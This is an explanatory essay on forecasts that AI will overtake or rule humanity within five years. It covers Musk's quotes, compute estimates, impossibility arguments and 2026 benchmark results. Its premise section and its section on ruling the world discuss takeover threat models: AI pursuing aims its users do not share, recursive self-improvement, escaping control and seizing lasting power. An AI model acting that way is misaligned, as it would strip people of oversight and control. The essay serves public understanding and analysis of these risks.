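# Will supercomputers rule the world within five years? The predictions and the case against them

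## What was predicted, and what it would have to mean

Since 2014, well-known people in technology have forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake humanity in about five years. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and co-founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015, has made the forecast most often. In headlines and conversation, it has become the stronger claim that supercomputers will rule the world within five years.

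The prediction that supercomputers will rule the world within five years combines several claims, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others. Some critics hold that no machine can match human intelligence. Others accept that machines may do so but regard today's programs as tools with no aims of their own. Many object only to the date. The forecasters' claims are also weaker than the headline and have changed from year to year.

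### What Musk said, and when

The series begins with a comment that Musk had not meant to publish. In 2014 he emailed it to Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers discuss ideas, and it appeared under a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* attributed its publication to a misunderstanding. The comment soon disappeared, but someone had taken a screenshot, and Langley's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* reported that the news site Mashable had confirmed that Musk wrote it. SlashGear's copy has "artificial general intelligence" where a copy on a discussion forum, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, has "artificial intelligence". The meaning is nearly the same, because both copies exclude "narrow AI", meaning programs built for one job.

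The later statements were public from the start. Musk made the 2020 forecast in an interview with the New York Times, which The Irish Times' *Elon Musk* reprints with light edits, and based it on his work with AI at Tesla. In 2023 he spoke to two members of the US Congress in a live audio conversation on Twitter, which CIOLook's *Digital Superintelligence can Exist in 5-6 Years* reported. In April 2024 he spoke with Nicolai Tangen, who heads the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), a hostile piece by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reproduces the key passage at length. The 2026 statements come from a conversation at the World Economic Forum in Davos, covered in Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026), an interview with The Economist, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), and several short posts on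 X. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes one of these posts.

| Date and occasion | Musk's words | Falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, comment on Edge.org | "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", or ten years "at most" | 2019, or 2024 at the latest | Langley |
| July 2020, New York Times | "a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans", in "less than five years from now" | July 2025 | The Irish Times |
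| July 2023, Twitter | He "would be surprised" not to see "digital superintelligence in roughly the five- or six-year timeframe" | 2028 or 2029 | CIOLook |
| April 2024, interview with Tangen | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Marcus |
| The same interview | The "sentient compute of AI" will "probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | April 2029 | Marcus |
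| January 2026, Davos | "AI could be smarter than any individual human this year" | End of 2026 | Firstpost |
| The same conversation | "within five years, it may be smarter than all of humanity combined" | January 2031 | Firstpost |
| July 2026, The Economist | "AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence", in "around five years" | About July 2031 | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| The same interview | Humans no longer in control in ten years (the interviewer's question, to which he assented) | About July 2036 | *Elon Musk on AI* |
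| August 2026, post on X | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | Marcus |
| November 2026, post on X | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Already here | Mint |

The predictions are mostly hedged with words like "may", "probably" and "my guess", and the first entry concerns an unspecified risk. Some of the dates have already passed, and Marcus counts the prediction for the end of 2025 as missed.

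Musk gave his fullest argument in an interview in April 2024. He said that the stock of computers dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every nine months, and that there were software breakthroughs as well. According to a Financial Times report of the interview, carried by The Irish Times, his forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up, a condition that shorter accounts omit. A year earlier, according to the same report, he had expected "full" artificial general intelligence by 2029.

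The table's entry on control is based on an ambiguous answer. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time. In the transcript, he answers that he thinks "it is unlikely", which on its own could mean the opposite of the table's entry. He almost certainly meant that continued human control was unlikely. He went straight on to say how hard it is to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of a far more intelligent species, and The Economist titled the video "humans will no longer be in control in ten years".

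Musk's statements in the autumn of 2026 are hard to reconcile. On 23 September, Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported his forecast that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. On 22 November he declared that superintelligence had arrived, in response to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Nobody had yet checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported on it the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk neither named the system he meant nor offered specific evidence, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out in reply that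 no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. About a week later, according to 1news.az's *Elon Musk*, Musk said that AI and robots would "eventually" surpass humans in every kind of activity, but gave no date. The last two statements are compatible only if superintelligence can arrive before machines are better than people at physical work, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one he used in 2023.

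Other AI leaders have made predictions similar to Musk's. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said early in 2024 that artificial general intelligence could come by 2030. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned on the day of Musk's November post that superintelligence was on its way, and Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him in its title, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. Neither predicted machine rule within five years.

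### How the headline came together

Each time, some of the coverage made the forecast stronger. In 2014, Langley's headline changed "something seriously dangerous" to a technology that "could kill us". Business Insider went further with the headline *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, and Bustle also reported that killer robots could appear in five years. The surviving copies of the comment don't mention robots, which Musk had talked about elsewhere.

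The changes in later years are smaller and harder to notice. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported the five-year prediction from the Tangen interview as AI smarter than "every human on earth". Readers will naturally take that to mean each human separately, but Musk had already predicted that for 2025 and was now talking about all humans combined. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, changed Musk's "may" to "will" in the headline and dropped "the sum of", although her opening line quotes him correctly. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that a super-persuasive superintelligence would defeat a great many people, perhaps including himself. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* reported this in its headline as AI exceeding the intelligence of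 most people, which is a different and much weaker claim.

None of this explains why the question mentions supercomputers or ruling the world. The supercomputer part seems to come from 2019, when Microsoft had just invested $1 billion in OpenAI. A press article that survives in a blog copy, *Supercomputer ‘will have human-level artificial intelligence’ in just 5 years*, drew on a Financial Times interview with Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer. He thought that the most benefits would go to "whoever has the biggest computer". He expected OpenAI to spend the money within five years, possibly much faster, to build a "human brain-sized model", and he saw "a chance that will be enough". In the headline, that chance became "will have", but even the headline predicted only human-level intelligence and didn't mention power over anyone.

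The prediction about ruling the world comes from the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Ducharme (2018) describes in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*. In the film, Musk warns that the developer of a "godlike" superintelligence could "take over the world" and become "an immortal dictator" whom nobody could ever escape. A human developer would not be immortal, so the quotes may combine two claims, one about the developer and one about the system itself. Ducharme gives no date for either.

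In the 2020 interview, Musk forecast that AI would overtake humans in less than five years, then added, "But that doesn't mean that everything goes to hell in five years." He expected things to get "unstable or weird". The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* included this qualification, but well below a headline and a subheading about an existential threat. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), a press release, left it out. It opens with the statement that Musk predicted in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years "on its way to becoming 'an immortal dictator' over humanity". That sentence combines the 2018 film with the 2020 interview and dates both to 2020. The release was promoting a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose title brought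 the phrase "rule the world" into this exchange.

Nobody seems to have said outright that supercomputers will rule the world within five years. An exact-phrase web search for "supercomputers will rule the world" found no one who had said it, though one search could have missed an interview. None of Musk's dated statements amounts to that claim. The closest, a July 2026 statement about human control, has a ten-year horizon. Alongside it, he told The Economist that the most likely outcome was an "age of amazing abundance", though he still put the risk from AI and robots above zero.

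### The machine and the program

"Supercomputer" refers only to the hardware. An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of chips, and it does nothing useful without a *model*, the trained AI program that runs on it and answers questions or writes software. The same machine can run a good model or a useless one, and it can run several models at once.

Programmers do not write out a model's behaviour rule by rule. A language model takes in a stretch of text, cut into short pieces, and computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers that determine its result are the *weights*, of which a large model has many billions. At first the weights are random, and so are the guesses. *Training* then repeats one step an enormous number of times:

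- run the model on a passage and compare its guess with the piece that really came next;
- work out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the guess better;
- move every weight a little in that direction.

Companies usually add further rounds of training that reinforce answers people prefer, or answers a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. After training, an ordinary model's weights stay fixed while people use it. A user who corrects a chatbot adds to the text the model is working from but doesn't change the weights.

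A model by itself turns an input into an output and stops. For longer tasks, developers put it in a *scaffold*, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and gives it instructions, memory and access to other programs. To repair a faulty program, for example, the scaffold passes the model the code and a description of the fault, and the model outputs a test to run. The scaffold runs the test, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model's output marks the job as done. The term AI *agent* usually refers to a model run in this way. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective, whereas a *tool* only produces an output when asked.

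*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, most often means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. The 2019 article on OpenAI defined AGI as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. The Financial Times in 2024 described it as AI able to beat the most capable individuals in any domain, which is far more demanding. A forecaster could predict the right date under the 2019 definition and still be a decade off under the 2024 one.

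*Superintelligence* ought to mean something higher still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis but could do little else would not qualify. Musk defined it in 2023 as "smarter than any human, at anything", which is close to what the Financial Times called AGI. Since the autumn of 2026 the word has also had a political use unrelated to ability. Kommersant reported that President Trump had signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Zerkalo.az's *Маск допустил, что может оказаться среди людей, побежденных суперинтеллектом* reported that he had only announced that he would sign one. Musk approved of the new name.

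### Four claims under one headline

The first claim is that AI will be better than any one person. This could mean beating the average adult at most tasks (the weak reading) or beating the best mathematician at mathematics and the best surgeon at surgery (the strong reading). Musk's phrase "any one human" suggests the strong reading, but his August 2026 post limits the claim to digital work, which excludes surgery.

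The second is that AI will be better than all people together. Musk himself called this "a higher bar", and it is also harder to define, because nobody has a scale for adding up human intelligence. Summing individual scores would miss the abilities that humanity gets from division of labour, institutions and stored knowledge. In April 2024 Musk avoided this problem by counting computing power. At his rate of growth, tenfold every nine months, the world's AI hardware would multiply about 4.6 million times in five years. That calculation shows only an increase in chips unless computing power is equivalent to intelligence, in which case AI would soon pass almost any estimate of humanity's total.

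The third claim is that AI will be hard to control. Wang made it in November 2026, when he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement, or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. This claim does not depend on the first two, because computer viruses have escaped control for decades with very little intelligence. It also does not imply the fourth, because something can escape control without ruling anybody, as those viruses have.

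The fourth claim is that AI will be in control. The frightening version is a *takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of the people affected. In a milder version, people gradually pass decisions to machines because the machines make them well. Wang meant this milder version when he rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Musk's July interview reads more like a handover than a takeover. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports his claim that AI will control almost everything "eventually", again without a five-year limit.

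Nearly all the statements in the table belong to the first two claims. The headline belongs to the fourth.

### The argument in six premises

To get from more and faster chips to rule within five years, one needs something like the following:

1. Enough computing power yields intelligence.
2. Machines will surpass people in all the abilities that matter.
3. They will pursue aims that their users do not share.
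4. They will improve themselves, and fast.
5. They will be able to turn superior ability into control of the physical and political world.
6. All of this will happen within five years.

Musk has asserted most of these at some point, though seldom together. Two of them appear in a remark he made in October 2014, a little before the Edge comment. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quotes him as saying that the trouble comes if a machine is "involved in recursive self-improvement" and has a "utility function" that is "detrimental to humanity". Recursive self-improvement is premise 4, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, without needing human researchers. A utility function is a mathematical statement of what a system tries to bring about, so a detrimental one is premise 3.

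An argument that relies on several premises is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gets about 26% for the conclusion (0.8^6). That figure can be too low, because some routes to the conclusion skip a premise. Ordinary research by humans could produce superhuman systems without premise 4, but more slowly, which would make premise 6 less likely. Even if premise 3 fails, people might still lose control by choosing to hand it over, or because a small group uses obedient machines to rule everyone else. That last possibility may be closer to what Musk was describing in 2018 than a machine rebellion is.

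## Does enough computing power produce intelligence?

Long before language models existed, researchers tried to use hardware alone to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extrapolated the past growth of computers to find the year they would catch up. Musk reasoned the same way in April 2024, when he forecast that AI's computing power would exceed that of all humans in five years.

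### From the retina to a date

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already programmed robots to do some of its work. By his count, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 (a hundred trillion) instructions per second. He predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

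The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain's computing power a hundred times higher, at 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computing power by about 2023. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years in the first half of the twentieth century and was now doubling every year. At that pace, an estimate of the brain that is a thousand times too low delays the date by only ten years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the same kind of estimate to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

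The record of these forecasts is mixed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his estimate of the computing power required rose over time. In 1974 he thought that 10^12 operations per second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. He raised the figure to 10^13 by the mid-1980s and to 10^14 in the 1990s. His forecast of hardware prices was better. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to manage 10^13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives up to 10^14 for a chip at about that price. Kurzweil was far too optimistic. He expected 10^16 operations per second to cost about $1,000 in 2023, but at the 2020 price they cost about $1 million.

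Neither man thought hardware would be enough by itself. In a talk reproduced in Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that most observers accepted the hardware forecast but that the software was "more controversial". Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed with his pupil. He thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and the field lacked ideas, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

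### A cluster measured in brains

The most careful estimate of the brain's speed is one Carlsmith made for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured speed in *FLOP* per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. His preferred method counts the signals that brain cells send each other. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between cells), and he thinks each cell most likely fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to compute the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

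Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, not of the minimum needed. He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that a bridge can be built with that many bricks but not how few would do. He also found some weak evidence that the range is too low. Scaling up artificial networks that predict the retina's output to the size of a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second.

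A real machine can now be set against these numbers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, identified Colossus, built by Musk's company xAI, as the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, or 2 x 10^20 in total, and needed about 300 megawatts of power. For the world as a whole, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an estimate of AI chips equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100, a chip that also performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing by the assumed speed of one brain gives the following:

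| Assumed speed of one brain, in FLOP per second | Brains in Colossus, March 2025 | Brains in all AI chips, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 20 million | 1.5 billion |
| 10^15 | 200,000 | 15 million |
| 10^17 | 2,000 | 150,000 |
| 10^21 | 0.2 | 15 |

On the central estimate of the brain's computing speed, Colossus had the raw speed of 200,000 people, but it did not rule the world. It would be slower than one person only on the estimate that Carlsmith considers unlikely. These totals are theoretical maximum speeds that leave out memory and the time chips spend waiting for data. The real figures are lower, but no plausible correction removes a factor of 200,000. Colossus would also perform as many operations per second while running an untrained model that produced gibberish.

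The same arithmetic applies to Musk's forecast about all humans. Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each total 8 x 10^24, about 530 times the computing power of the world's AI chips in January 2026. If the chips' total grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues found for the leading machines, it would pass humanity's late in 2032. Assuming 10^13 per brain moves that date to late 2027, and assuming 10^17 moves it to late 2037. With 10^15 per brain and Musk's own growth rate, tenfold every nine months, the date would be early 2028. His forecast for 2029 is therefore not absurd as an estimate of computing power, but that is very little guide to what the chips will be able to do.

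### What the computing power is for

Computing power matters to intelligence mainly through training. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Training also takes far more computation than running the finished program, because the program has to run over and over while it learns. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Moravec foresaw this arrangement in 1998, when he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers, to work through large training sets under human supervision, and their results to go into many robots with modest processors.

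By a rough estimate, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years. Colossus at full speed would do that in about 80 minutes, and a 100-day training run would use around 1,800 times as much arithmetic. If models lagged behind people only for lack of arithmetic, they should have caught up already. Several things could explain why they haven't. Today's models may learn far less from each example than a child does, the estimate for the brain may be too low, or the comparison may be unfair because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain before birth. We can't tell from this calculation which explanation is right, but better methods could help in each case.

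A training method that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic has the same effect as doubling the size of the cluster. Companies have improved their methods, gathered more data and bought more chips all at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to progress. Pilz and colleagues are probably right to call the growth in computing a major driver, but the next tenfold increase may not help as much as the last.

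From 2019 to 2025, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, roughly half from using more chips and half from using better ones. The amount of computing used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. A training run can grow faster than the machine it runs on because it can also last longer. Growth in the largest systems has since sped up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

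Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had less power, about 946 megawatts, but ranked first in computing capacity in another Epoch comparison, *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026. That is about 1.4 x 10^21 FLOP per second, which exceeds even the upper figure for a brain that Carlsmith considered unlikely.

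Power supply may slow this down. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect money and chips to be available and regard electricity as the main obstacle, though companies could get around it by spreading one training run over several sites. Even the faster recent growth is much slower than tenfold every nine months, although Musk was talking about all AI computers, not the largest one.

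### The argument that no computer can do it

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that all this hardware is beside the point. In their view the obstacle is mathematical, and faster machines do nothing to remove it. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, kept the core argument of the first edition of 2022. The press release for that first edition, from the University at Buffalo, likened artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and added that engineers could not even match the cognitive performance of a crow. The argument has three premises:

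1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex dynamic system.
2. Mathematics cannot model such a system adequately.
3. A computer can run only what mathematics can model.

If all three hold, no computer will ever have human-level intelligence, in five years or five thousand.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book uses to define a complex system. Its elements and boundaries change over time, different elements interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy keeps it away from equilibrium, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, small differences at the start can grow large, and averages do not predict its path. Weather and stock markets fit this definition, but a clock does not, because its parts stay the same and equations describe it well. Simon is not certain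 that the brain fits, because neuroscientists disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review that shares the book's title, finds the case that the mind is a complex system very compelling, and the first premise is plausible enough to grant.

The second premise is much more ambitious. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it with the idea of *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a gamble as an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100,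 a player with as many wins as losses has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average over all players is about $13,000 because of a few enormous winners.

They then apply this to machine learning. Training minimises the average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where f is the model, x_i an input, y_i the right output and ℓ the size of the error. This average reliably predicts later errors only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep producing cases from outside any past distribution, so no training set can ever be adequate.

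This argument has two gaps. First, the gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code model it perfectly, so a non-ergodic process is not necessarily beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their example is simpler than real complex systems, so their argument has to depend on the openness of those systems. Second, when new cases differ from the training examples, the theory no longer guarantees success, but failure doesn't follow, since people who move to a foreign country have no guarantee either and usually manage.

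Simon makes a related objection about what it means to cope with a complex world. The best tools people have for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If such models are good enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they aren't, people can't cope either. He also cites two NASA asteroid missions, DART and OSIRIS-REx, as signs that engineers can often find a good enough approximation when they want one badly enough.

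Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligence is the ability to respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and that the brain has this ability. However, they call themselves strict materialists, so in their own view a physical process produces it. They need to show that only a living organism could contain such a process.

The best evidence on their side comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), written by a reader of that blog, notes that the worm has only 302 neurons and that biologists have mapped every connection, yet they still can't model its behaviour. That should worry anyone who plans to build an intelligent machine by copying a brain cell by cell. But that failure, as of 2023, doesn't show that it can never be done, which the premise requires. Saba objects that "never" is a very long time and that someone may discover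 the mathematics that mental processes require. A few months earlier, Smith had said in the University at Buffalo release that this would take a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus.

Saba's other objection, to the third premise, is that people can build things they can't model. In the programming language LISP, for example, a program can rewrite itself while it runs. No known mathematics predicts in general what such programs will do, but ordinary computers can run them. Similarly, the developers of language models choose the training procedure but do not work out in advance what the billions of weights will do.

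The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, from physics, offers a more direct way around the third premise. It holds that a universal computer, if necessary a quantum one, can simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. The first two replies are fair, and they rule out any practical plan to simulate a brain particle by particle. The third doesn't help their case, because an exact simulation of a person's brain would be as intelligent as the person, who can't predict an open environment either. They also say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. Their thesis is therefore about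 a limit on what people can find out, which is harder to establish for all time than a limit on computers.

### Must a machine copy the brain?

The conclusion follows from the three premises only with a fourth premise, that a machine must reproduce the system behind human intelligence to match what that system does. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the best a computer can achieve to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. If partial emulation is enough to match what human intelligence does, the comparison counts against their argument.

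Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from producing a new thing of the same kind. Predicting where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore requires an accurate copy of that hurricane. Meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even when they can't make that prediction. Uploading a person's mind to a computer may require copying that particular mind, but building an intelligent machine only requires producing something with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human. Simon adds that if complexity does turn out to be necessary, a computer may be able to supply it. A neural network in training has several of the seven features, since its weights keep changing and the process can get stuck in one region and never visit the others.

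Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, including language models. They argue that partial models can never add up to the whole because the brain needs all its processes working together, and they cite the effects of drugs and psychiatric illness as evidence. But a drug that impairs reasoning shows only that the brain's reasoning depends on its chemistry. A machine might reason without that chemistry, as an electric car runs without petrol. As the Astral Codex Ten reviewer says, the brain does much besides produce intelligence, and nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would need. The reviewer concludes that the book rests very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions", which seems about right.

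### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) make a different impossibility argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that a computer could be intelligent but deny that anyone could make it so by training. They imagine an engineer who can freely sample human behaviour and use any learning method, known or unknown. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves as people do somewhat more often than chance. They offer a proof that, unless a standard assumption of computer science is false, this problem is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows out of all proportion to its size.

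If that is right, the growth in supercomputer power is almost irrelevant. If each extra unit of problem size doubles the computing time, a machine a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time, since 2^20 is about a million.

In a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. Even if learning is intractable for data in general, human behaviour is one particular source of data and may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for how real learning methods favour some patterns over others. The objection is strong. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also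 intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but delivery firms find good routes every day. The original argument may still explain why training takes so much data and computing, but it doesn't show that training must fail.

### Does ruling the world take human intelligence?

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine will ever have general intelligence, the title of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, would not follow. Rulers have not always been the most intelligent people in their countries, and a machine might need only a few abilities, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, to do great harm. Smith grants that machine learning can outperform humans in confined settings with fixed rules. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer adds that people already let opaque software handle a growing share of their affairs, and that creating decision processes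 too fast for humans to follow doesn't require general intelligence.

Keeping control is harder than doing harm, though, because people who are losing power change their tactics, form alliances and switch things off. A system that could handle only situations resembling its training data would eventually meet one it couldn't handle. So the argument about novelty, if sound, would make a machine takeover much less likely, even without Landgrebe and Smith's separate claim that no machine can have a will. The same limitation would be less of an obstacle to people who use narrow systems to gain power, since those people could deal with the surprises themselves.

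The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the book's points about complexity may show that no one can guarantee AI is safe, rather than that AI is impossible. If people can build systems that they can't model, they can't prove in advance how those systems will behave.

Experiments can help answer whether machines can deal with novelty. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that tests using constantly renewed problems, kept out of the training data, will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from that data.

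## What the strongest systems can and cannot do

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about fresh problems is one of the few impossibility claims that anyone can check within a year or two, and the 2026 results mostly go against it. These results also bear on the argument's second premise, that machines will surpass people in all the abilities that matter.

### Better than people at what?

A machine can surpass people at one task, at many tasks or at all of them. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human and does nothing else. A system could beat the best specialists at mathematics, programming and translation and still be very bad at running a hospital. Bostrom defines superintelligence as surpassing people in virtually all domains. Musk generalized from one task to all of them in November 2026, when he took a single proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived.

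That step makes sense only if intelligence is one quantity, so that a machine good enough to prove a famous theorem must be good at most other things too. Riemer and Peter (2026) object that there is no single scale of intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and worse than people in others. They think that even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few humans would make. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, an ability that a system can have to different degrees in different areas.

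This would explain why nobody has a scale for adding up human intelligence, but it is a weaker argument against a takeover, because a machine would need only the abilities that taking power requires. A very uneven system could succeed if persuasion alone or breaking into computers alone were enough. But if a takeover required both, plus long-term planning and sound judgement, the weakest of these abilities would limit the system.

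### Fresh problems

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June, with 43 problems in Tier 4. A correction of that size can't explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but faulty questions can lower a model's score.

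ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to the test that Landgrebe and Smith had in mind. It places a model in small, unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September.

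That last figure, 62.7%, comes from the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different scaffold, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing long inputs. Only the 62.7% belongs in a comparison over time. But the 37-point gap shows how much can depend on the ordinary software around a model, since the weights were the same in both tests.

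The benchmark tests a limited kind of novelty, as Landgrebe and Smith could point out, because its environments resemble one another and companies can practise on the published examples. Still, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on problems missing from the training data, and within six months models went from solving almost none of the benchmark to solving most of it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

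An open problem in mathematics is a stricter test, because no training data can contain the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Some press reports still described it as unchecked three days later, but two organisations had already certified it.

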